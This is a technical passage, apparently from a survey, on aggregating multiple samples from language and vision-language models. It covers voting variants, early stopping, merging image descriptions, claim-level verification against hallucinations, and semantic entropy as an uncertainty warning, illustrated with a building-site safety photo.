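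Another option is to ask the model whether each of its answers is correct and weight each vote by the probability it assigns to "true". *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) introduced this method. According to *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), it matches the accuracy of a plain vote with over 40% fewer samples on average. But how reliable these ratings are depends on the model. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Sakai, Song and Larson tested them on Qwen3-1.7B, a small text model, at a temperature of 1.5. A correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

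Even a useful confidence score works better for weighting votes than for choosing one sample. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports results for 16 samples per question on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A plain vote scored 78.6%, a confidence-weighted vote 79.1% and the single most confident sample 77.8%. At least one sample was right on 87.2% of the questions. Trained aggregators, covered in the next section, try to recover more of the correct answers that lose the vote.

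Usman and colleagues designed a way to weight votes on images. For each sample they measured, on average, how strongly the model favoured some words over others and what share of its attention went to the image instead of the text. They multiplied the two averages, ranked the samples by the product and gave the sample of rank r out of N a weight of (N − r) / (N − 1). With five samples the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If the top two answers are "unclipped" and the other three are "clipped", "unclipped" wins by 1.75 to 0.75.

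This raised average accuracy across the three models from 55.4% with a plain vote to 56.4%. Taking only the top-ranked sample gave 53.8%, so agreement among samples was a better guide to the right answer than the quality score. The method also needs the model's internal attention values, which commercial services do not normally provide.

### Delegated votes

Sakai and colleagues drew 128 samples per question and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most frequent answer but could transfer part of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. A group kept most of its vote if its samples mostly agreed and transferred most of it if they were divided. Groups that received part of a vote could transfer it again, until every part of every vote was assigned to an answer.

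On 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten used unrelated arguments to reach their answer, while the six reasoned similarly. Enough votes moved from the majority to the minority that the right answer won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

In a simplified model with two camps, Sakai and colleagues derive when this happens. Let k of n groups be in the majority and m in the minority. For each camp, r is the ratio of votes passed on to votes kept, and λ is the share of passed-on votes that crosses to the other camp. The minority wins if

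n(r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > k − m

where 1 marks the majority and 2 the minority. In the philosophy question the left side was 5.4 and the right side was 4. This formula predicted the winner on 96.5% of the less clear-cut questions.

The formula does not depend on which answer is true. On an engineering question, the groups that chose the wrong answer were more united than those that chose the right one, and delegation favoured the wrong answer. Among the less clear-cut questions, delegation was right and the majority wrong on 366, and the reverse was true on 185. The method needs many samples with written reasoning to compare, so it is poorly suited to a handful of one-word image labels.

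### Stopping early

A five-vote majority can be decided early, because once one label has three votes, the remaining votes cannot change the result. *EMS* (2026) uses this rule to stop votes among several models early, and it works equally well for repeated samples from one model. If each call independently returns the same yes/no label with probability 0.9, stopping early takes 3.3 calls on average instead of five and always gives the same result as the full vote.

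Other rules save more but accept some risk of a different result:

- In ESC, as *BARS* (2026) defines it, sampling stops once a set number of answers in a row are identical.
- Adaptive-Consistency, which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains, estimates the probability that the leading answer would stay ahead with unlimited votes. If the top two answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, this is the part of a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution that lies above 0.5. A lead of 3–0 gives 0.94, 4–0 gives 0.97 and 4–1 gives 0.89. With a threshold of 0.95, sampling could stop after four identical answers.
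- The Martingale Majority Certificate allows for the fact that someone who checks after every vote has many chances to stop on a lucky streak. By the approximate formula in *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026), an error rate of 5% takes about nine unanimous votes.

These guarantees concern the model's most probable answer, which can still be wrong. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves that, with suitable settings, a stopping rule of this kind finds that answer with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The usual proofs also assume independent samples, so they do not cover a procedure that shows the model its earlier answers.

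Bahuguna tested a simple rule that draws eight samples, accepts the leading answer if at least six agree, and otherwise takes a vote of 64. Compared with always taking 64 votes, the rule used 63% of the samples for Qwen2.5-7B and 71% for Llama-3-8B, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points. Stopping early saves much less when only five votes are planned, and requesting answers one at a time is slower than requesting them in parallel. Sampling in small batches is a compromise between saving samples and saving time.

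### When the majority is wrong

Sometimes the right answer is among the samples but loses the vote. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) studied such cases with three text models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics problems. They found that the 24 samples for a problem tend to share a few answers, and that the most common answer is the one the model reaches most reliably, whether or not it is right. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the majority vote was right on 94.5% of the problems. Always choosing correctly between the two most common answers would have raised this to 97.3%. Drawing 56 samples instead of 24 did not help any of the three models.

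The model can review its solutions before the final vote, but when Cai and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.1%. A small gain in an earlier run did not replicate. Improving on the vote is difficult because the majority is usually right. Of the 1,319 problems, about 1,249 had a correct majority and 70 did not. A review that fixes 14 of the 70 produces no net gain if it also introduces errors in just over 1% of the others.

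Letting the model read the competing solutions also did worse than the vote. On harder problems where the samples disagreed, the best version scored 70.9%, against 77.0% for the majority. Showing only the candidate answers worked better on another hard set, raising accuracy from 64.7% to 70.6%. These results all come from text-only mathematics, but a reconciling pass that reads several image descriptions and chooses a label does a similar review. For fixed labels, majority voting is the safer default until a test on labelled images shows that the reconciling pass does better.

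ARBITER, the method that did help, keeps the majority answer unless new evidence outweighs it. The model first writes a one-sentence interpretation of the problem for each of the top two answers. It then solves the problem again in two ways, once stating its own interpretation first and once starting from one of those already written. Let b, f and g be the votes from the original samples and from these two sets of new solutions, with 1 for the majority answer and 2 for its rival. The score is

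Δ = ln[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f ln[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g ln[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)]

where r_f and r_g are the shares of new solutions that end in one of the two answers. The rival wins only if Δ is above zero. In one case the original vote was 18 to 4 for a wrong answer, but the new solutions favoured the rival by 13 to 8 and 4 to 0. With 24 and 4 attempts, the three terms are about −1.34, 0.39 and 1.61, so Δ is 0.66 and the right answer wins.

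Across the nine combinations of model and problem set, ARBITER overruled the majority 168 times. It corrected 78 wrong answers, changed 35 right answers to wrong ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the other 55 cases. The largest gain in accuracy was 3 percentage points, on the problems where Llama-3.1-8B had the most room to improve. Accuracy did not change in one combination. Each decision took about 28 solutions on top of the original 24.

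## Reconciling free-text descriptions in a final pass

Voting requires matching answers, but two descriptions of the same photograph almost never match word for word. A vote on the site manager's five full descriptions would therefore give each one vote. Splitting the descriptions into claims makes counting possible, but counting claims is still harder than counting labels.

Claims can overlap without being identical. "A scaffold", "a metal scaffold" and "a scaffold covered in netting" all mention a scaffold but differ in the details. The agreement rate depends on whether these are counted as one claim or three.

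Omissions cause a different problem because they are ambiguous. The question "Is there a ladder?" gets a yes or no from every sample, but if four of five descriptions don't mention a ladder, the model may have found none or may have written about other things. An agreement rate of 0.8 for "no ladder" counts every omission as a "no", which is reasonable for a large object in the foreground but much less so for something as small as a harness clip.

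The final pass can output one sample unchanged, write a new description from all the samples, or split the samples into claims and keep those with enough support.

### Choosing one sample

Universal Self-Consistency, a 2023 method, replaces the count with a judgement by the model. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as prompting the model to examine all the sampled solutions and choose the most coherent one. The output is one of the samples, word for word, so this step cannot add an error that no sample contains.

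Choosing one description also cannot remove an error from an otherwise good sample. Suppose each description makes 20 claims, and each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. A single description then has a 36% chance of being free of errors, and the chance that at least one of five is free of errors is 89%. A perfect judge could therefore usually pick an error-free one, but models are far from perfect judges, and even an error-free description may lack details that the other four contain.

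In *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested selection on text-only questions with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o mini. Each model read three of its own samples and was told to consider their consistency and choose a correct one. The researchers compared this with a majority vote over four samples, which takes the same number of calls. Selection beat the vote in two of 14 combinations of model and test, tied in two and lost in ten. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 38.4% with selection and 41.1% with a single answer at temperature zero. Li and colleagues suggest that standard training teaches models to write answers but gives them little practice in judging them.

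### Writing a new description: IC3

Chan, Myers and colleagues (2023) built an early form of the whole procedure in *IC3*. Captioning models of the time wrote one short sentence per image, such as "A cake sitting on top of a red plate", and left out much of what the image showed. Chan and colleagues wanted one sentence that covered more, for uses such as describing pictures to people who cannot see them. They also hoped to filter out errors, but their method and measurements put more weight on completeness.

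They sampled ten captions per image from one of three captioning models, BLIP, BLIP-2 or OFA. They set the temperature to 1.15 for BLIP and 0.95 for OFA because the captions then varied roughly as human captions do. GPT-3 then received the ten captions, without the image, and generated a single sentence. The software searched for the most probable sentence instead of sampling one, so this step resembles a final pass at temperature zero.

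Chan and colleagues wrote the prompt to encourage GPT-3 to express uncertainty. They presented the captions as the work of "different (possibly incorrect) people describing the same scene", asked GPT-3 to describe everything and to "identify when you're not sure", and started its answer with "I'm not sure, but the image is likely of". In fact, one model wrote all ten captions, so three captions that mention a cat are weaker evidence of a cat than three people's separate reports would be.

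With the invitation to doubt, 62.5% of the summaries contained a word such as "possibly" or "likely", compared with 4% without it. When human raters compared the two kinds of summary, they judged the hedged one more correct 72% of the time and the other one 18% of the time. Part of this gain may come from hedged sentences such as "there may be a knife" being hard to call wrong. Such a sentence can still help someone who cannot see the image, but it is of little use to a system that needs a yes/no label.

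Raters also compared the merged sentences with the captioning models' usual single captions. The table shows how often they preferred each, and the remaining cases were ties.

| Captioning model | More helpful: merged / single | More correct: merged / single |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | 53% / 33% | 49% / 34% |
| BLIP | 52% / 33% | 43% / 36% |
| BLIP-2 | 52% / 37% | 44% / 43% |

The captions clearly became more helpful, but the gains in correctness were smaller, and for BLIP-2, the newest of the three models, the difference in correctness could easily be due to chance. When raters scored captions one at a time, none of the differences in correctness was statistically significant, and BLIP's score fell from 3.95 to 3.88 out of 5.

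To measure detail, Chan and colleagues tested how well a caption could be used to find its image in a large set. They ranked the images with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. A caption scored 1 if its image ranked first, ½ if it ranked second, and so on. On MSCOCO images, merging raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.75 for OFA and from 0.50 to 0.73 for BLIP. On Flickr30K, it raised the average from 0.66 to 0.81 for OFA and from 0.50 to 0.74 for BLIP. These are relative gains of 22% to 48%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 84%" does not match its table of results. The merged captions also contained more of the nouns that people used for the same images, rising from 27% to 35% for BLIP.

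A smaller test on 200 images separates the effect of sampling from the effect of rewriting. Chan and colleagues had raters compare captions in pairs and converted the results into chess-style ratings. BLIP-2's single captions scored 1,367. The rating rose to 1,534 when GPT-3 rewrote one caption and to 1,675 when it worked from ten, so more than half of the improvement with ten captions came from rewriting alone. Noun coverage, by contrast, did not improve when GPT-3 rewrote one caption, but rose from 26% to 35% with ten. With 100 captions, coverage rose to 37%, but the rating fell to 1,623.

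The method could not reliably remove hallucinations. Three of the ten captions for a photograph of a bathroom mentioned a cat that was not there. GPT-3 had no way to check, and the merged sentence ended with "there may be a cat present". A majority rule would have removed the cat. Chan and colleagues report that in other cases an invented object reached the final sentence without a hedge.

### Merging answers to text questions

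IC3 doesn't include a comparison with voting, but Li and colleagues' study of text-only models does. Besides selection, they tested a method they call generative self-aggregation, in which the model reads three of its own answers, including the reasoning, and writes a new one. For questions with a fixed answer, they ran this last step at temperature zero. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, and GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.

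| Test and model | One answer at T = 0 | Vote over 4 | Select from 3 | Merge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 82.5 | 86.4 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 87.1 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 89.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 14B | 94.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | 93.5 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| GPQA, Llama 3 8B | 32.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| GPQA, Gemma 2 9B | 31.7 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 34.8 |
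| GPQA, Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.5 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 41.7 |
| GPQA, GPT-4o mini | 41.1 | 40.4 | 38.4 | 42.2 |

Merging beat the single answer in all 14 combinations of model and test, by 1.0 to 5.3 percentage points. It beat the vote in ten, by at most 1.8 points, tied in one and lost in three. Its advantage over selection was largest on questions where only one of the three samples was right. It also solved some questions that all three samples got wrong, which neither voting nor selection can do.

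With Llama 3 8B on harder mathematics problems, merging worked best with five samples and got slightly worse with more, while voting kept improving. Li and colleagues suspect that the small model handled so much text poorly. GPT-4o mini showed no such decline.

These tests have fixed answers, so voting was already possible. Li and colleagues also tested merging on free-form tasks, where voting isn't possible. Merging raised GPT-4o mini's win rate against a stronger model's chat answers from 48% to 56%, and Llama 3 8B's from 28% to 29%. However, the final step for these tasks used a temperature above zero, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The results show that merging can improve free text, but not whether it removes invented objects.

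In the previous section, a model that read competing solutions to mathematics problems scored about six points below a plain vote. Zhao and colleagues found mixed results when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, merged eight of its own solutions to competition problems. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to read eight solutions and write its own, rewarding it only if the final answer was right. The table gives accuracy in percent.

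| Competition | One sample | Majority vote | Untrained merging | Trained merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 |

Untrained merging scored lower than the vote on two of the four tests, while trained merging scored higher on all four. Each test has only 30 problems, but the same pattern appeared when the small model merged solutions from a larger one, Qwen3-8B. Trained merging gained most where the samples were widely split and did about as well as the vote where most samples agreed.

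The choice of training problems strongly affected accuracy. Zhao and colleagues called a problem hard if the majority of its eight solutions was wrong. On AIME 2024, training on hard problems alone gave 64.2%, barely better than no training, while training on all problems gave 66.2%. Training on all the hard problems plus half as many easy ones gave the best result. A model trained only on hard problems gets no practice in accepting a correct majority.

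A team could train a reconciling pass for image descriptions in the same way, but would need a reward for each description. Software can score a mathematics solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, but before it could score descriptions, someone would have to list what thousands of images do and do not contain.

### Splitting samples into claims

When merging descriptions, the model selects which details to keep. A team that wants a fixed rule can instead split the samples into claims and keep those that appear in at least k of the N samples. The table shows how often this rule keeps a claim with five samples, depending on how often the model makes that claim.

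| The model makes the claim in | Kept if in 1 of 5 | Kept if in 2 of 5 | Kept if in 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of descriptions | 23% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20% of descriptions | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 80% of descriptions | 99.97% | 99% | 94% |

The rule treats true and false claims alike. If the model invents a ladder in 20% of its descriptions and mentions a real gap in the guardrail in another 20%, no value of k removes the ladder and reliably keeps the gap.

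Asking about each claim directly adds evidence that the count lacks. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, developed a method for this called TACO. It starts from one answer, not several samples, and has four steps:

1. A text model splits the answer into minimal facts and turns each into a yes/no question, such as "Is there a truck?"
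2. The text model rewords each question several times.
3. The VLM answers every version with the image in view, and the majority answer stands.
4. The text model, which does not see the image, rewrites the original answer to fit the results.

Liu and colleagues reword the questions because changing the temperature does too little to vary a yes/no answer. They also avoid negative questions. Their models often gave inconsistent answers to "Isn't there a ball in the image?", even when they answered "Is there a ball in the image?" correctly.

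TACO has two ways to score confidence in a majority answer ā from n versions of a question. One is the agreement rate, and the other weights each matching answer aᵢ by the probability pᵢ that the model gave it:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = ā] pᵢ

If four of five versions of the ladder question get a "no", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the agreement rate is 0.8 and the weighted score, C, is 0.64. The weighted score did better than the agreement rate on POPE, the yes/no test of whether objects are present, but the two did about equally well on free descriptions.

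The table shows the results for free descriptions on the AMBER benchmark before and after TACO, using the plain agreement rate. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Mentioned objects that are not in the image | Real objects covered | Descriptions with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.7 → 6.5 | 51.1 → 48.5 | 49.5 → 29.1 |
| CogVLM2 | 11.3 → 7.6 | 61.9 → 59.1 | 50.9 → 36.6 |
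| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.7 → 5.3 | 63.3 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 28.4 |

Hallucinations fell in all three models, but the descriptions also lost a few real objects. The improvement was smallest for Qwen2.5-VL, which hallucinated least to begin with.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On POPE's questions about randomly chosen objects, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 83.5% to about 89%, but CogVLM2's fell from 88.5% to between 86.1% and 87.4%, depending on the version of TACO. On MM-Hal, a set of 96 open-ended questions, LLaVA's average score rose from 1.85 to 2.25 with the plain agreement rate and to 2.53 with the weighted score. CogVLM2's score fell from 2.71 to 2.59, although its hallucination rate also fell slightly. Both models improved on HallusionBench, which uses misleading images and questions.

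A shift towards answering "no" may explain part of this, because a checker that leans towards "no" deletes true claims along with false ones. On HallusionBench, CogVLM2 answered "yes" too often by 17 percentage points without TACO, and too rarely by 7 or 8 points with it.

TACO generates questions only about what the answer mentions, so if the description leaves out the unclipped harness, TACO won't check for it. The method also needs many calls. Checking a description with 20 claims, using five versions of each question, takes 100 short VLM calls and 22 text-model calls. Extending it to the claims from several samples would catch details that one answer misses, but would require even more calls.

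### With or without the image

A reconciler that cannot see the image can only rearrange what the samples contain. Information theory makes this precise. If V is the image, S the set of samples and Y the merged description, and Y depends on the image only through the samples, then

I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; S)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reconciler may know that ladders are common on building sites, but it has no evidence about this photograph beyond the five texts. If the same five texts came from a site with a ladder and from one without, it would give the same answer for both.

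Chan and colleagues expected that a summariser with access to the image would largely fix IC3's failures, but in 2023 they knew of no general-purpose model large enough for the job. Many VLMs can now do it, but it is still unclear whether a model given several descriptions actually uses the image.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested a related ability in 15 open models. They prepared 800 pairs of similar-looking images, mostly from mathematics, with a question whose answer differs between the two images. After a model had reasoned about one image, they replaced that image with the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own text, and let the model continue. In a separate test on two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a new user message asked the model to look again. The table gives accuracy in percent on the new image.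 "Thinking" versions are trained in long reasoning.

| Model | New image, no earlier text | "Let me check" in the model's own text | Request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

When the models themselves wrote that they would look again, they mostly kept to what they had already written. Accuracy fell further as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning. When a user asked them to look again, the large model recovered most of the lost accuracy and the small one recovered less.

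A possible cause is the models' attention, which determines how much each new word draws on earlier parts of the input. In most of the layers Shi and colleagues examined, attention to the image rose about twice as much after a user's request as after the model's own "let me check". When they doubled the attention on the image, accuracy for the small Thinking model rose from 36.6% to 54.8% without any request from the user.

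In a reconciling pass, unlike in this test, the samples describe the right image, there are several of them, and they usually arrive in a new request. This is closer to the last column of the table, which is encouraging. But the small models still lost 8 to 11 percentage points to the misleading text, and the unanimous but incomplete descriptions of the harness could mislead a reconciler in a similar way. A final pass should therefore include an explicit instruction to check each claim against the image. Output such as "I have checked the image again" is not evidence that the model did so.

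Giving the reconciler the image also has a disadvantage, because the reconciler then acts as one more sample that can overrule the others. If one description correctly mentions a gap in the guardrail and the reconciler fails to spot it in the image, it may delete that detail. A reconciler that sees only the descriptions cannot make this particular mistake, and it needs less compute because it has no visual tokens to process.

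### Describing images one at a time

Writing descriptions before summarising can help even when the summariser could have seen the images. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, came across this while studying a VLM's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks that activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept, such as a dog with its tongue out. To name a feature, a researcher collects the image regions that activate it most and looks for what they have in common.

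Liao and colleagues automated this in two steps. A VLM described each image region separately, then a larger text model summarised the descriptions. For comparison, they also gave a VLM all the image regions at once and asked for the common concept. The two-step method produced a name for 98.8% of the features at one layer of a standard autoencoder. The direct method produced names for a much smaller share at every layer they compared. For one feature, the two-step method returned "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire", while the direct method returned "no common characteristic". The texts that activated the same feature repeatedly mentioned Big Ben.

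The percentage counts features that received a name, whether or not the name was right, and the two methods used different models. The task also differs from repeated sampling because each description covers a different image. The researcher is looking for what the images have in common, whereas an element that recurs across descriptions of one image may just as well be a mistake that the model makes every time. The study supports writing down what each image shows before comparing the images, but it doesn't show that five descriptions of one photograph are better than one.

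### The building site under each rule

Suppose one of the five descriptions correctly mentions a gap in the guardrail, another mentions the nonexistent ladder, and none mentions that the harness is unclipped.

| Rule | False ladder (1 of 5) | Real gap in the guardrail (1 of 5) | Unclipped harness (0 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every claim | Stays | Stays | Missing |
| Keep majority claims | Goes | Goes | Missing |
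| Model merges, without the image | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Missing, unless guessed |
| Model merges, with the image | Goes if the model checks it correctly | Stays if the model checks it correctly | Appears only if the model notices it now |
| VLM answers a question about each claim | Goes if the VLM answers "no" | Stays if the VLM answers "yes" | Missing, because no question covers it |

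Keeping every claim suits a first search for hazards, where a person can dismiss a false ladder in seconds, but it works less well with each additional sample because invented claims accumulate. Keeping only majority claims gives a cleaner description but deletes the gap, which is the most important detail. A reconciler that can't see the image can't distinguish the false ladder from the real gap, because each is mentioned once. A prompt that asks for everything, like the one in IC3, tends to keep both, perhaps with a "possibly", while a prompt that asks for consensus tends to drop both.

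Only the last two rules can treat the ladder and the gap differently, because those rules check the image again. The manager can also combine rules by having the software accept claims that appear in at least three descriptions and ask the VLM separately about each of the others. In this example that means two extra questions, or ten if each has five versions, instead of a hundred or more.

No rule reliably recovers the harness, so the manager has to ask about it, for instance by adding "Is the harness clipped to an anchor point?" to the questions for every photograph, whatever the descriptions mention.

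### How merged descriptions go wrong

A merged description can become too cautious to state anything definite. For example, one of IC3's sentences describes a tennis player "wearing either red or green and white". If some samples call the harness attached and others call it loose, a reconciler may write that the worker "wears a safety harness". Every sample supports that sentence, but it omits the most important fact, which is whether the harness is attached. A prompt can prevent this by requiring the reconciler to list conflicts separately.

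Merging can also produce statements that appear in no sample. Chan and colleagues note that if half of the captions mention a dog and half a cat, the summary may include both, though the image shows one animal that the captioner could not identify. For a photograph of a cyclist, one version of their prompt led to a sentence that placed the scene in "various cities" and listed seven, from Tallinn to Frankfurt. They found that such sentences often contain many commas, and that replacing any summary with more than seven commas by a newly generated one reduced the problem.

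The freedom to write something new let Li and colleagues' models solve questions that every sample got wrong. In mathematics, a new answer can follow from correct steps in several wrong solutions, but samples provide no such basis for a visual detail that none of them mentions. If the reconciler did not see the image, any new object it adds is a guess. Software can catch many of these guesses by splitting the merged text into claims and flagging each one that matches nothing in the samples.

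The order of the samples can matter too. A vote gives the same result in any order, but a model reads the samples as one long text, so reordering them changes its input. Even at temperature zero, the model might keep the ladder when it appears in the first description and drop it when it appears in the third. Running the pass on the same samples in three or four orders shows which claims depend on the order. The team can then count how many samples include each of those claims instead of leaving the decision to the reconciler.

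### Evidence on the whole procedure

A direct test would run the whole procedure with one VLM and, on the same images, compare the merged description with a single description and with the result of a vote. The studies in this section cover parts of that test.

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, used a similar structure, but with only text, to solve puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They ran five copies of DeepSeek V3.2 at a temperature of 0.5 to describe patterns in the examples. They then gave all five descriptions to the same model at temperature zero, which wrote a program to carry out the rule. This method solved 57.5% of 400 puzzles, compared with 15.5% for one direct answer and 30.0% for one answer with structured reasoning.

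Merging alone does not explain the gain, because the system also ran each program on the example grids and submitted the two best candidates. A description of a photograph can't be tested this way. Moghe and Chin found that the system chose well among its candidates and failed mostly because none of them was right. When they let the model send out new explorers after a failed attempt, the score rose to 67.25%. The equivalent for image descriptions would be a reconciler that can request another look, such as a closer crop, when the samples leave something unclear.

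| Study | What the final step reads | Final step | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Ten captions of one image | GPT-3, without the image | One caption |
| Li and colleagues | Three answers to a text question | Same model, at temperature zero for fixed answers | One answer and a vote |
| Zhao and colleagues | Eight solutions to a mathematics problem | Small model, with and without training | One solution and a vote |
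| Liu and colleagues | One answer about an image, plus yes/no checks | Text model, without the image | The original answer |
| Moghe and Chin | Five sets of notes on a text puzzle | Same model at temperature zero, plus program checks | One answer |

These results make it likely that merging several descriptions produces a fuller description than a single call, but they are weaker evidence that it produces a more accurate one. In Li and colleagues' comparison, which is the closest to the procedure, a temperature-zero merge consistently beat a single answer but only narrowly beat a vote. The clearest reductions in hallucination came from TACO, which asks the VLM new questions about the image.

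A team that plans to use the procedure can run the missing comparison on a few hundred images whose contents it knows. The team should score invented objects and missed details separately, since a method can improve one and worsen the other. The comparison should include a final pass that rewrites just one description, as well as a single unedited description and a majority rule. In IC3, rewriting one description produced more than half of the improvement in human ratings, and it needs two model calls instead of eleven.

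## Disagreement among samples as a warning

A reconciled answer does not show how far the samples agreed. If all five samples for a photograph label a worker's fall protection "in place", the vote returns "in place". It returns the same label for a second photograph if three samples give "in place" and two give "missing", although that photograph needs a closer look much more than the first. A team that keeps the split can use it to trigger abstention, which means withholding the answer or sending the case to a person. For fixed labels, this warning takes almost no extra work because the team has already generated the samples.

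### Semantic entropy

With free text, someone first has to decide which answers agree. Semantic entropy, a measure from research on text-only models, does this by meaning. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample N answers to the same question at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by mutual entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other.
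3. Find the share pₖ of the answers that falls in each group k, and compute H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

"The worker wears a helmet" and "the worker has a helmet on" entail each other, so they share a group. "The worker wears a red helmet" entails both of them, but neither entails it, so it gets its own group. A language model usually makes these judgements, and its mistakes affect the score.

Suppose the manager asks ten times what the harness is attached to. Six answers mean the guardrail, three mean an anchor point and one means nothing at all. The entropy is

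H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Some papers use base-10 logarithms, which turn 0.90 into 0.39.

Entropy depends on the size of every group of matching answers, not just the largest, which is all the agreement rate measures. Splits of 6–3–1 and 6–1–1–1–1 both have an agreement rate of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.90 and 1.23. For yes/no labels, the two measures always rank images in the same order, so the agreement rate is enough.

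Some versions of semantic entropy weight each answer by the probability the model gave it. The version above, which only counts answers, is called discrete semantic entropy and works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

### Scoring the warning

Researchers usually judge such an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct answers flagged as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

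For example, take two wrong answers with entropies of 0.90 and 0, and three right ones with entropies of 0, 0 and 0.33. They form six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The first wrong answer has a higher entropy than all three right ones, which gives 3 points. The second ties with two right answers, which gives half a point each, and falls below the third, which gives none. The AUROC is the total of 4 points divided by the 6 pairs, or 0.67.

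AUROC does not measure what share of the accepted answers are wrong, because that also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a score flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, and the rest are accepted. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 760 are accepted and 5% of those are wrong. If 500 are wrong, 600 are accepted and 33% of those are wrong.

### Agreement predicts correctness better than attention does

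In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used the VLM Reliability Probe to test how well agreement among samples predicts correctness on images. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 from three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The agreement rate correlated with correctness at about 0.43. On a hard version of POPE, a yes/no test of whether objects are present, the agreement rate had an AUROC of 0.78 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.81 for PaliGemma and 0.79 for Qwen2-VL.

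The correlation of 0.43 between agreement rate and correctness means that, statistically, agreement accounts for about 18% of the variation in correctness (0.43² ≈ 0.18). Some shortfall from a perfect correlation is unavoidable, since the correlation could reach 1 only if all right answers had the same agreement rate and all wrong ones shared a lower one. But even when all ten samples agreed, about one answer in eleven was wrong (90.8% were right).

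Mann and colleagues also found no support for the popular idea that a model is more reliable when its attention is sharply focused on one part of the image. Across 3,090 examples, they measured how widely the attention was spread and how many separate clusters it formed, and the correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, both indistinguishable from zero. Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, so the models do need what they attend to. But the shape of the attention did not show whether the model had interpreted those patches correctly.

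A heat map of a model's attention is a poor reason to trust the model's answer. In one photograph, a dog on a surfboard wears a red collar. PaliGemma's attention formed a single tight cluster, but the model answered that the dog had no collar. A second paper on the same experiments, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), describes an image of three baseball players for which the attention formed three clusters, but the model answered "four" with a probability of 92%.

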